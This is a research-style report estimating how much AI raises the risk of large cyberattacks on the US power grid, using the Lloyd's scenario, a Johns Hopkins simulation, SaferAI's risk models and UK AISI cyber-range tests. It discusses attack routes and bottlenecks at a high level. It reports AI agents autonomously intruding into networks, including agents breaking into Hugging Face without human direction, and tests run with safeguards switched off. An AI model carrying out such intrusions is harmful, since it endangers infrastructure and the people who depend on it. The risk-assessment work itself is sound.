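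Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, showed similar caution in 2021, when criminals encrypted its office computers. They had not reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down anyway and took about six days to restart it. But a blackout affecting 93 million people would put operators under much more pressure to reconnect, and they could start with plants that had nothing in common with the damaged ones. If they reconnected those plants within two days, the outage would be more like the 2003 blackout than the Lloyd's scenario.

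The physical damage is also uncertain. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands, but they had switched off its protection first. Nobody has done this to a generator in normal service at a power plant, let alone to 50 in quick succession.

Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it within the 1-in-200-year level that insurers must be able to survive. This doesn't mean such an attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, because the return periods in *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) come from 1,102 American outages between 2002 and 2014, and the large ones were mostly due to extreme weather. Some entries also can't be right. One thunderstorm in July 2012 is listed as a loss of 330,000 megawatts, far more than the scenario's whole region uses at its peak. Lee and colleagues later simulated the attack to better estimate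 its odds.

### What $100 billion of damage means

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, or about $143 of damage per person per day.

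Other figures suggest this price is reasonable. *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, Knake's memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the cost of the 2003 blackout at $4–10 billion. If the 50 million people affected lost power for one day on average, each person-day cost $80–200. The direct losses in the Lloyd's scenario are about $173 per person-day.

Both figures are uncertain. The Cambridge researchers multiplied the undelivered electricity by its estimated value to each part of the economy, using values from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria. The values fall as an outage goes on, because the first hour does the most harm. The survey's values stop at 48 hours, so the researchers used the 48-hour value for anything longer. This could overstate the cost if people adapt, or understate it if water, fuel and food begin to run out.

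A larger uncertainty is which losses to count. Lloyd's headline figures include five years of lost output across the American economy, with weaker exports, consumption and business confidence. In the mildest version, total losses are about $690 per person per day without power, four times the direct losses. At that rate, a week-long blackout would cause $100 billion in losses if it affected about 21 million people. A $100 billion attack could therefore be a national catastrophe or close to the minimum for a wide-area, long-duration outage, depending on which losses are counted.

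GovAI describes the $100 billion blackout as four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. Counting person-days without power, rather than dollars, gives a similar ratio. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most about 140,000, so the blackout would be at least about 5,000 times larger. If customers in Ukraine waited three hours on average instead of six, the ratio is 10,000.

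A $100 billion loss is less unusual when spread over a year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) found that major outages cost American customers an average of more than $67 billion a year over seven years, and $121 billion in 2024. But those losses came from many separate events, and unaffected regions could send crews and equipment. If a single attack cut power to 100 million people, many of the regions that would normally send help would need it themselves.

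### Two routes, and no single obstacle

GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, so that the shortage lasts until the equipment is repaired or replaced. Or they could trigger a cascading failure and then stop operators from restoring the grid.

Damage to equipment lasts even if the attackers lose their access, but they have to cause it site by site. A cascading failure requires fewer targets because the grid's own relays spread it. Knake cites a scenario in which losing nine transformers would cause widespread outages. But a cascade leaves most equipment undamaged, so operators can usually restart the grid within a day or two. To make the outage last a week, attackers would have to keep interfering with the restart.

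GovAI concluded that the limit on both routes is operational capacity, meaning the people, money, organisation and time to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. It found no narrow technical bottleneck, such as a piece of malware that only a few specialists could write. If there were one, an AI model that overcame it might suddenly make the whole attack feasible, and developers could test their models for that one skill.

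Those targets differ from one another. Knake counts 3,300 American utilities and 55,000 substations, and expects a serious attack to need months of planning and a team with broad expertise. The attackers would have to get into each organisation, find a way from its office network to its control systems, learn what the equipment does, and stay hidden until the rest of the operation was ready. One failure might not matter, but they would need to succeed at enough sites on the same day.

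In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a state prepares an attack on the American grid for use in a future crisis. The attack cuts off 3–5 gigawatts of demand and about a million customers. At two and a half people per customer account, 100 million people are about 40 million customers. The attackers would need the equivalent of 40 such attacks, or a cascading failure that cut off as many customers, and they would then have to keep the power off for a week.

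Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argued that solar panels, batteries and scattered control systems multiply the targets an enemy must disrupt, which could make a long, widespread outage harder to cause. But companies called aggregators now control many of these small devices together. An attacker who could take over an aggregator's system might disrupt thousands of devices at once.

Researchers also disagree about which equipment attackers would target. The Cambridge team chose generators, while others have worried more about transmission equipment or internet-connected appliances. In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar attribute much of the disagreement to inconsistent ways of modelling attacks. GovAI's conclusion depends less on the choice of target, since an attacker would need to coordinate work at many sites either way.

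### Which parts of the work could AI do?

A large part of operational capacity is skilled labour, which AI agents can increasingly supply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) identifies skilled labour as the main constraint on the number of cyberattacks and argues that frontier AI is removing that constraint. Once an agent can map one utility's network, an attacker can run copies of the agent against hundreds of other utilities. Agents can also read equipment manuals, adapt software to different controllers and sort through stolen documents, which would take specialists a long time.

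AI agents can also do some of the coordination. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out autonomously. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, dividing the work among themselves without human direction. Much of a grid attack also consists of breaking into ordinary computer networks, though the physical part does not.

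Information about the targets is harder for AI to replace. A model may be able to explain how a type of relay works, but not how a particular utility has set it or which lines its operators would rely on in an emergency. Attackers have to steal those details from each utility. AI would then help them understand what they had stolen, as it apparently did at the water utility in Monterrey.

Attackers also need a way to test their plan. In Slowik's account, the 2016 attack on Kyiv failed to do lasting damage because of errors in the malware. An AI model might have caught such errors in the code, but finding out whether a real turbine or substation would respond as expected requires an accurate simulation or a laboratory with the same equipment. A state can pay for one, but a small group with good AI models probably can't, at least for the variety of equipment on a national grid. Neither could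 rehearse on the live grid without alerting its operators.

An attack is harder to keep secret when it has more targets. Suppose each utility has an independent 2% chance of discovering the intruders and warning the others before the attack. An operation against 10 utilities would then stay secret 82% of the time, but one against 100 would stay secret only 13% of the time. Reusing the same malware saves effort, but one utility's discovery can then expose the intruders everywhere else. In the Lloyd's scenario, several companies notice odd traffic, clean the infected machines and tell nobody, partly to protect their reputations. The attack might have failed if one of them had shared what it found.

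AI could raise or lower these odds. If it cut months of preparation to days, defenders would have much less time to notice an intrusion. But hundreds of AI agents working quickly may leave more traces than a few patient people, and a mistake at one site might expose the intrusions at the others.

AI would mainly add speed and reach for a state that already has the laboratories, intelligence and staff for such an attack. GovAI thinks fear of retaliation already restrains these states outside wartime. A smaller group would gain more, because AI would supply labour it could not otherwise afford, but it would still need substitutes for the state's laboratories and intelligence.

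### Keeping the power off

Whether a region stays without power for a week depends on how much equipment needs replacing, whether operators can run the rest by hand, and whether the attackers can keep attacking.

The generators in the Lloyd's scenario are out of service for an average of three and a half to five and a half months, depending on the version. Large transformers could take longer. Security Magazine reported some years ago that replacing them might take years, because manufacturers often build them to order, many come from abroad and they are difficult to transport. By then, the American power industry had begun a pilot programme to place spares where crews could move them in an emergency. Shared spares help most after the loss of a few transformers of a common design, because an attack that destroyed dozens could exhaust the supply and a spare built for one substation may not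 fit another.

Repair time is a poor guide to how long a blackout will last. If a generator fails, distant plants can often make up its output. Losing every transformer at a major substation is worse for the area it serves, because the grid may have plenty of power but no way to deliver it there. Even then, engineers may be able to reroute power or ration it through rolling blackouts. To keep 100 million people without power through damage alone, attackers would have to destroy more equipment than the grid could work around.

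No publicly known cyberattack on a power system has destroyed a large transformer. Johansmeyer (2025) points out that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Operators can restore software from backups and close breakers that intruders have opened.

Ukrainian utilities restored power by operating equipment manually, which American utilities might find more difficult. According to Knake, most experts believe that the complexity of the American grid would make it hard to switch to manual operation, and some newer systems may not have manual controls at all. He recommended requiring utilities to maintain the ability to operate manually and to practise it every year. They would also need enough workers, since a few crews can visit 30 substations but staffing several hundred around the clock would take far more.

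Stockton thinks an enemy would keep attacking while crews tried to restore power. In his 2026 study of a possible war with China, these attacks delay restoration for weeks. The attackers would exploit the fragility of newly restarted sections of the grid, and might not need to destroy anything if they could keep forcing operators to start over.

Keeping the power out for a week would still be hard. Iberia's recovery took up to 16 hours, and at that pace an attacker would have to black out the region about ten times in a row. If each attempt had an 80% chance of working, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. The attacker could improve these odds by striking before power was fully restored, or by doing enough damage at the start to slow restoration. But operators would learn from each attempt, and they could disconnect control systems from outside networks and send staff to the most important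 sites. Each new attack would also use up hidden access that the attacker might not be able to replace.

The blackout would also hinder the attackers, because anyone working from abroad, human or AI, needs a connection to the target. In the Lloyd's scenario, mobile networks last only several hours before their batteries and generators begin to fail, and internet service fails too. Malware already inside could act without a connection, but it would have to work despite any changes the operators had made. An AI agent running on the victim's own computers might adapt better than a fixed script, if those computers had power and enough capacity to run it.

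Poor communications would hurt defenders at least as much. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an attack across several sectors would disrupt digital communications and expose a gap in federal leadership of the response. It therefore recommends a physical operations centre where officials could work face to face.

Stockton considers cyberattacks together with physical ones, and notes that the American grid has almost no defence against drones. His argument is therefore stronger evidence about what China could do in a war than about what hackers could do on their own.

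Ukraine is the best evidence of how much force it takes to keep a grid down. Power Magazine reports 1,065 attacks on Ukrainian energy infrastructure up to the end of 2024 and another 1,225 in 2025, including one strike with 450 explosive drones. Yet in *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, a report for the US Congress, Humphreys (2024) found that Ukraine had prevented a wholesale collapse and kept critical services running, though with cuts and interruptions. Even explosives, which do damage that software rarely can, had mostly caused shortages rather than one long national blackout.

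The comparison with Ukraine has limits. American operators would face their first such campaign without the experience that Ukraine's engineers gained as the attacks went on. Malware could also strike hundreds of sites in the same minute, whereas missiles and drones arrive in waves. Green Deal Ukraina concluded from Kyiv's experience in the winter of 2025–26 that, beyond a certain point, restoring electricity no longer restores services, because pipes and other equipment are damaged by then. A blackout in severe cold might reach that point in less than a week.

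### Why $10 billion is easier

GovAI judged attacks that cause $10 billion of damage to be qualitatively easier. At $143 per person-day, that is 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The accidental 2003 blackout was close to the second case and may have cost $10 billion, even though nobody was trying to stop operators from restoring power.

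An attacker aiming to cause $10 billion in damage could therefore skip the hardest part of the larger operation. One cascading failure during high demand might be enough, so the attacker might not need to destroy scarce equipment or obstruct grid operators during a week of restoration. It would also matter less if, after the first day, the malware stopped working or defenders found every intruder.

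An attacker could instead cause smaller, longer outages. If the attack on a million customers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lasted a week, it would cause about 17.5 million person-days of outage, or $2.5 billion in losses at the same cost per person-day. Four such attacks would reach $10 billion. An attacker could plausibly prepare four with a much smaller organisation than 40 would need, and with less risk of discovery. AI labour might close more of the gap here, because a capable group would be adding a few targets to what it could already manage instead of multiplying its whole operation.

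Even this would be 500 to 1,000 times as disruptive as the 2015 attack in Ukraine. The attackers would also need the cascade to spread. It would take a simulation to estimate how many plants they would have to disable at once, and how sharply the odds rise with each additional plant.

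## How fast do the odds rise as attackers get better?

Lee and colleagues built such a simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 2018. They estimated how often attackers would succeed in the Lloyd's scenario, which involves damaging 50 generators to black out the north-eastern United States. The odds rose steeply with skill. Attackers who succeeded at 10% of the power plants they targeted reached their goal in 7% of simulated campaigns, while those who succeeded at 20% reached it in about 60%. If AI doubled attackers' success rate at each plant, a blackout could therefore become much more than twice as likely.

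The simulation begins with an attack already under way, so it can't give the chance of a blackout in a particular year, which also depends on how many groups attack and how often. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, included both factors in a set of nine models published in December 2025. Neither project had good data on real attackers, and their results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

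### How the Johns Hopkins simulation works

Lee and colleagues used government data on the region's power plants in 2014. They left out nuclear plants, as the Lloyd's scenario had, and also wind and solar farms, which would need a different kind of attack. That left 244 plants with 698 generators of at least 100 megawatts each. To succeed, the attackers had to damage generators with a total capacity of 18,000 megawatts, the loss that Lloyd's expected to start a cascading failure.

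The most important number in the simulation is the plant compromise rate, the share of attacked plants where the attackers become able to damage generators. It is the product of three chances: getting into a plant's control room, finding generators at the plant that the attack could damage, and overcoming the devices that protect them. If these chances are 50%, 50% and 40%, the plant compromise rate is 10%, so attackers can be good at breaking into control rooms and still have a low rate.

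In the main version, the attackers work down the list of plants from largest to smallest. The computer draws a random number to determine whether they compromise each plant. It draws another to determine whether they damage each large generator at a compromised plant, because an attack can fail even after months of preparation. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario controlled 70 generators and damaged 50, so Lee and colleagues gave each generator a five-in-seven chance of damage. A campaign succeeds if 50 or fewer damaged generators add up to at least 18,000 megawatts.

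The researchers ran 500,000 campaigns for each set of assumptions. In some versions they removed the limit of 50 generators, and in others they made the 20 largest plants impossible to compromise. The table gives the percentage of campaigns that succeeded.

| Plant compromise rate | At most 50 generators | At most 50, with 20 largest plants protected | No limit on generators | No limit, with 20 largest plants protected |
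|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 7.3% | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 54.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

### Why the curve is so steep

The odds rise steeply because the goal is fixed and there are many separate targets. The 698 generators have a total capacity of about 202,000 megawatts. If attackers with a 5% plant compromise rate tried every plant, they would damage about 7,200 megawatts on average, after allowing for generators that survive the attack. At 10% the average would be about 14,400 megawatts, and at 20% about 28,900. The average reaches the goal of 18,000 megawatts at a compromise rate of about 12.5%.

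Luck can't make up for a large shortfall, because good and bad luck at different plants partly cancel out. Ten coin tosses may well produce seven heads, but a thousand will almost never produce 700. In the version with no limit on generators, the 17.4% success rate implies that luck typically moves the total by about 4,000 megawatts in either direction. Attackers with a 10% rate therefore need fairly good luck, those with a 5% rate need extraordinary luck, and those with a 20% rate fail only if they are very unlucky.

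Another version of the simulation supports this explanation. When Lee and colleagues let the attackers target plants and generators of any size, the capacity they could attack rose to about 270,000 megawatts. At a 10% rate, attackers would then damage about 19,300 megawatts on average, slightly more than the goal, and 59.4% of campaigns succeeded. The attackers were no more skilled, but they had a third more generating capacity to target. They also had to damage 111 generators on average, which would give defenders many more chances to notice them.

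The limit of 50 generators also makes the choice of targets matter. The average large generator has a capacity of about 290 megawatts, so 50 of them would total only 14,500 megawatts. Attackers who chose plants at random reached the goal in 6.8% of campaigns, even when they compromised every plant they tried. When they started with the largest plants, they always reached it. They would not need AI to find those plants, because the US government publishes their sizes.

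### Protecting the largest plants

The table also shows that, at a 20% plant compromise rate, protecting the 20 largest plants (only 8% of the total) cut the attackers' success rate from 59.5% to 7.3%. Without those plants, the attackers rarely found 50 generators large enough to reach the goal.

This benefit depends on the limit of 50. When attackers could move on to smaller plants without that limit, protecting the 20 largest cut their success rate only from 99% to 85.8%. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario stop at 50 because they fear that defenders will notice them, so the limit roughly represents the risk of discovery. Lee and colleagues called the number arbitrary. A better model would include the chance that somebody notices the attack as it spreads.

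Protecting the largest plants works best against moderately skilled attackers. At a 10% success rate, it cut attackers' overall success from 17.4% to 1.3%, even with no limit on the number of generators they could attack. At 40%, attackers with no limit always succeeded despite this protection. If AI raised the success rate to 40%, extra security at a few large plants would help mainly by forcing attackers to work longer and leave more traces.

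### What a doubling would mean

Suppose AI doubled attackers' plant compromise rate and changed nothing else. With a limit of 50 generators, the effect would depend on the rate they started from:

- From 5% to 10%, the chance of success would rise from 0.05% to 7%. This is a 140-fold increase, but most campaigns would still fail.
- From 10% to 20%, it would rise from 7% to 59.5%, the largest increase in percentage points.
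- From 20% to 40%, it would rise from 59.5% to 98.5%, which is less than double.

Nobody knows where real attackers are on this curve. An analyst who thought starting rates of 5%, 10% and 20% equally likely would put the chance of success at 22% before the doubling and 55% after it. That is a 2.5-fold increase, far less than the largest one above. Most of the 22% comes from the 20% starting rate, at which attackers were already dangerous without AI.

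Attackers might not have to improve very much to double the plant compromise rate. The rate is the product of three chances, so raising each by about a quarter is enough. For example, chances of 50%, 50% and 40% would become 63%, 63% and 50%, and the rate would rise from 10% to about 20%.

But AI probably wouldn't raise all three chances equally. Getting into a control room mostly requires breaking into computer networks. Damaging a generator depends partly on the machine's design, and overcoming its protection depends on how the plant has set it up. If attackers had chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, and AI made entry certain but did nothing else, their overall success rate would double from 10% to 20%, which is the most that better entry alone could achieve.

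Other attackers with nearly the same starting rate might gain much more. Suppose their chances were 20%, 70% and 70%, which also gives a rate of about 10%. If they could always break into the network, the rate would rise to 49%, and their campaigns would almost always succeed. Knowing which barrier stops most attackers is therefore as important as knowing the overall rate. Progress in AI hacking matters a great deal if most attackers fail to break into the network, but it may have little effect if the generator's protection is what stops them.

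### How far to trust the simulation

The 7% chance of success depends on how Lee and colleagues interpreted the Lloyd's scenario, whose figures contradict one another. They matched the scenario to a plant compromise rate of 10%, and the resulting 7% seemed to agree with Lloyd's description of the attack as improbable. Lloyd's wrote that 10% of compromised control rooms gave access to vulnerable generators, and that protective devices stopped the attack in 57% of control rooms. Together, these figures give a compromise rate of about 4%, even if attackers can enter every control room. But the attackers in the scenario overcame protection in about 43 control rooms, and Lloyd's counted 261 plants with large generators, which suggests a rate of about 16%. The chance of success would be close to zero at the 4% rate and well above 7% at the 16% rate.

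The simulation also leaves out detection. Once attackers compromise a plant, they keep control until the day of the attack. In reality, defenders might find them, or the plant might replace a computer and lock them out by accident. At a 20% plant compromise rate, successful attackers compromised an average of about 15 plants, so they must have tried roughly 75. If each attempt had a 1% chance of exposing the whole campaign, they would stay hidden about half the time, and their chance of success would fall from 59.5% to about 28%.

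Detection would lower the odds of a successful campaign, but the odds would still rise as attackers improved. Better attackers would fail less often and need fewer attempts, so they would stay hidden more often. If 40% of attempts succeeded, attackers would have to try only about 30 plants and would succeed in about 73% of campaigns.

The calculation also assumes that success at one plant has no effect on the odds at the next. Yet plants may share an owner, equipment or operating procedures. In the extreme case, the same weakness would work at every plant or at none. Attackers with a 5% chance of finding it would succeed in about 5% of campaigns, instead of 0.05%. But at a 20% chance, they would succeed in only about 20%, instead of 59.5%. Shared weaknesses would therefore make a blackout much more likely when attackers are weak, but might make it less likely when they are strong. The odds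 would also rise much less steeply as attackers improve, so doubling their skill would little more than double their success rate.

The goal of 18,000 megawatts is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues described it as a guess based on one figure for peak demand, and they didn't test other values. If losing 9,000 megawatts were enough, the average damage would reach the goal at a plant compromise rate of about 6% instead of 12.5%. If it took 36,000 megawatts, the rate would have to be about 25%.

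Real cascades don't have a fixed threshold. In 2025 the Iberian grid, which is smaller, collapsed soon after losing about 2,000 megawatts of generation, because its voltage was already too high. An attack on a mild night with plenty of spare power might have to do far more damage to start a cascade than one on a hot afternoon. The location of the lost generators would also matter. The simulation counts each generator's maximum capacity rather than its output at the time, but damaging an idle generator causes no sudden loss of power.

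Even if all these assumptions held, success in the simulation would mean only that a cascade began after attackers damaged a certain amount of equipment. Lee and colleagues did not model how long people would go without power. They noted that attackers might start a cascade more easily by disconnecting generators without damaging them, but the grid would then recover sooner.

Some assumptions favour the attackers, such as treating every large generator as vulnerable, although some designs may be harder to damage. But the researchers kept the chance of damaging a generator on the day of the attack at five in seven, even for very skilled attackers. If AI helped attackers write more reliable malware and raised this chance to 100%, the average damage would reach the goal at a plant compromise rate of about 9%.

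Better data could narrow the range, but attacks on power systems are too rare and too varied to provide it. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed employing teams of friendly hackers to test plants across the grid continuously and measure the overall compromise rate. They knew of no precedent for this and acknowledged that such a team might accidentally cause a power cut. Without such measurements, the simulation is better evidence that the odds could change suddenly than that AI has brought attackers close to the point where they do.

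### From one campaign to a yearly risk

The researchers behind *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the SaferAI report, used a formula that covers what the Johns Hopkins simulation leaves out:

**Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The Johns Hopkins curve gives only the chance that a campaign succeeds. The yearly risk also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose they launch a campaign like the one in the Lloyd's scenario once every 50 years on average. With a 7% chance of success, the yearly risk would be 0.14%. If AI doubled the plant compromise rate from 10% to 20%, the yearly risk would rise to about 1.2%. If AI also doubled the number of campaigns, it would rise to about 2.4%, or 17 times the original risk. The 50-year figure is only an illustration, but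 any other starting frequency would give the same 17-fold increase as long as the yearly risk stayed small.

SaferAI applied the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Its most detailed published example is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. SaferAI estimated that, without AI, 10 such groups each made 200 attempts a year, each attempt had a 6.4% chance of success, and each success cost the victim about $800,000. Multiplying these figures gives expected losses of about $102 million a year.

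SaferAI calculated the 6.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack. It used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to divide the attack into steps such as getting in and moving through the network. Nine steps had a real chance of failure, and the attackers' chance of success at each was between 50% and 90%. Most attempts fail because the attackers have to get through all nine. Small improvements compound for the same reason. If AI raised each chance by 8% of its value, for example from 50% to 54%, the overall chance of success would double.

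This breakdown helps separate the different effects of AI. AI might bring in groups that previously lacked the skill, let existing groups attack more often, make each attack more likely to work, or increase the damage. SaferAI found that no single effect dominated in all nine models. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts attract more police attention and require more equipment.

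### Estimates from people and from a language model

SaferAI needed to know how much AI would change each number in the formula. No experiment had measured this, so the researchers used expert judgement and scores from two tests, Cybench (a set of 40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (which uses real software flaws). They asked experts how well attackers would do at each step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

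Researchers need to translate test scores into estimates of real risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many AI companies define dangerous hacking ability by test scores or narrow scenarios that are only weakly connected to evidence about harm. They recommended a Bayesian network, the type of model SaferAI used. It links the parts of an attack by their probabilities, so researchers can update the final estimate when they learn more about any one part.

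Nine of the 43 human cybersecurity experts SaferAI invited gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. They worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight models, including both infrastructure models, SaferAI simulated experts by prompting a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

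Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware model. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts were much more cautious about quantities such as the number of attackers, with some estimates up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. If the same pattern holds for infrastructure, the simulated experts have underestimated how much AI adds to the risk. But nobody has tested this, and the risk to power grids is harder to estimate because there are far fewer attacks to learn from.

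The simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain even for ransomware, a common crime that companies and governments have studied closely. With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated yearly losses ranged from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, a roughly 200-fold difference.

### What SaferAI found about infrastructure

One of the two infrastructure models describes an attack on a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power for several hours to several days. The other describes the attack that cuts off about a million of the seven to nine million customers that a larger company serves in several states. In both, the attacker is a national government that wants to avoid full-scale retaliation.

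According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm and each attack's chance of success in both infrastructure models. Expected harm rose further with a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task on both tests. The simulated experts thought the AI of October 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks on the larger company, but that the more capable model probably could.

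Stronger AI also drew more attackers to large infrastructure than to small infrastructure. But successful attacks rose less for large companies, perhaps because they are better defended. AI might therefore encourage groups to attempt more ambitious attacks before it enables them to succeed. Defenders would still have to spend time and money on these attempts, but counting them would exaggerate the danger of a blackout.

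SaferAI advised against using its exact figures to make decisions, and some of its results show why. In two of the nine models, those for espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts mentioned that unreliable AI tools could hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges excluded some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average, even where AI had not made attacks less dangerous. The infrastructure results could contain similar errors that are harder to spot.

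The test scores were also rough inputs. In October 2025, the best BountyBench result the researchers knew of was five solved tasks, some among the easiest and others among the hardest. The researchers treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks. Their Cybench figure came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. AI models have become much better at hacking since then, so the estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably a better guide to late 2026.

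The event in the larger infrastructure model is still much smaller than a wide-area, long-duration outage. About 2.5 million people lose power, an eighth of the number in the illustrative lower bound, and the attackers destroy no equipment.

In the Johns Hopkins simulation, doubling the plant compromise rate from 10% to 20% makes a blackout 8.5 times as likely, because many attacks have to succeed in the same campaign. A cascade could then spread the outage to companies that the attackers never touched. In SaferAI's formula, doubling the chance of success only doubles the expected harm, so multiplying its result by eight, or by 40 to reach 100 million people, would not give the risk of a larger blackout. SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. They asked experts for the average harm and how uncertain it was, and suggested modelling extreme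 losses separately in future.

Two other simplifications raise the estimates. SaferAI assumed that attackers could use an AI model's full abilities despite any safeguards from its developer. It also left out improvements in defence, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Is it better to ask experts directly?

SaferAI's researchers defended their approach in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a plain-language account on the forum LessWrong. They compared their work to the first large study of accident probabilities at American nuclear plants, published in 1975. Critics attacked that study, and the nuclear regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that minor faults were a larger source of danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults.

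One commenter doubted that the comparison held and thought SaferAI should ask experts how much damage they expected. Their answers can account for things the formula leaves out. Attackers may rush to copy a profitable attack, companies may spend more on defence once losses mount, and governments may step in. The commenter also argued that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they probably disagree with how the researchers combined the steps.

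The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give a single total may be imagining different attacks. A breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. But they accepted that their model could not capture how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and said that its reliance on two tests was probably its main limitation. They hoped to use both methods in future and compare the results.

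*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a small expert survey that applied the direct method to a related risk, worm attacks. Worms are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if the relevant AI capability became widely available. It is still unclear which method is more accurate, because there have been too few real attacks to check either one against.

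The commenter's objection matters especially for power grids. Ransomware groups make thousands of attempts, so defenders' responses change the averages gradually. A single successful attack on the grid might lead every utility to disconnect its control systems from outside networks, which could sharply reduce the chance of repeating it. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in a simple way by giving the attackers only one attempt in many years. If, with AI, failed attempts took little effort and were hard to notice, attackers could keep trying. Five independent campaigns with a 7% chance each would have a 30% chance of at least one success.

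## How well do AI systems attack industrial control systems in tests?

AI agents now break into simulated company networks reliably, and in a few tests they have then taken control of industrial equipment. There is less evidence about attacks on the equipment, and some of it comes from firms that sell protection against them. No published test has simulated an attack on many power plants at once.

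Most of the tests use a cyber range, a simulated network where researchers can run attacks without harming anyone. They give an AI agent a goal, such as taking over the whole network, and record how far it gets without human help. These tests are harder than capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model looks for weaknesses in a single small system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs both kinds of test. No model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag exercises before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

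### Breaking into company networks

An attacker who wants to reach a utility's control system often has to get through its office network first. AISI tests similar work with a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

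The simulated company was an easy target because the models started with access to its network, nobody was defending it, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say how well it would do against a well-defended one.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, it is a company network, not a power plant (abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded whenever they finished a run, but an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

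Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools when needed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

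These results have several limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. No defenders responded to the intrusions. A misconfiguration also gave the models an unintended foothold inside the network, which weakens the evidence that they can defeat good security. But real networks contain such mistakes too, as the attackers in Poland found.

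GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably high, because a model that solved it only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all the runs took place on one network, so they are poor evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

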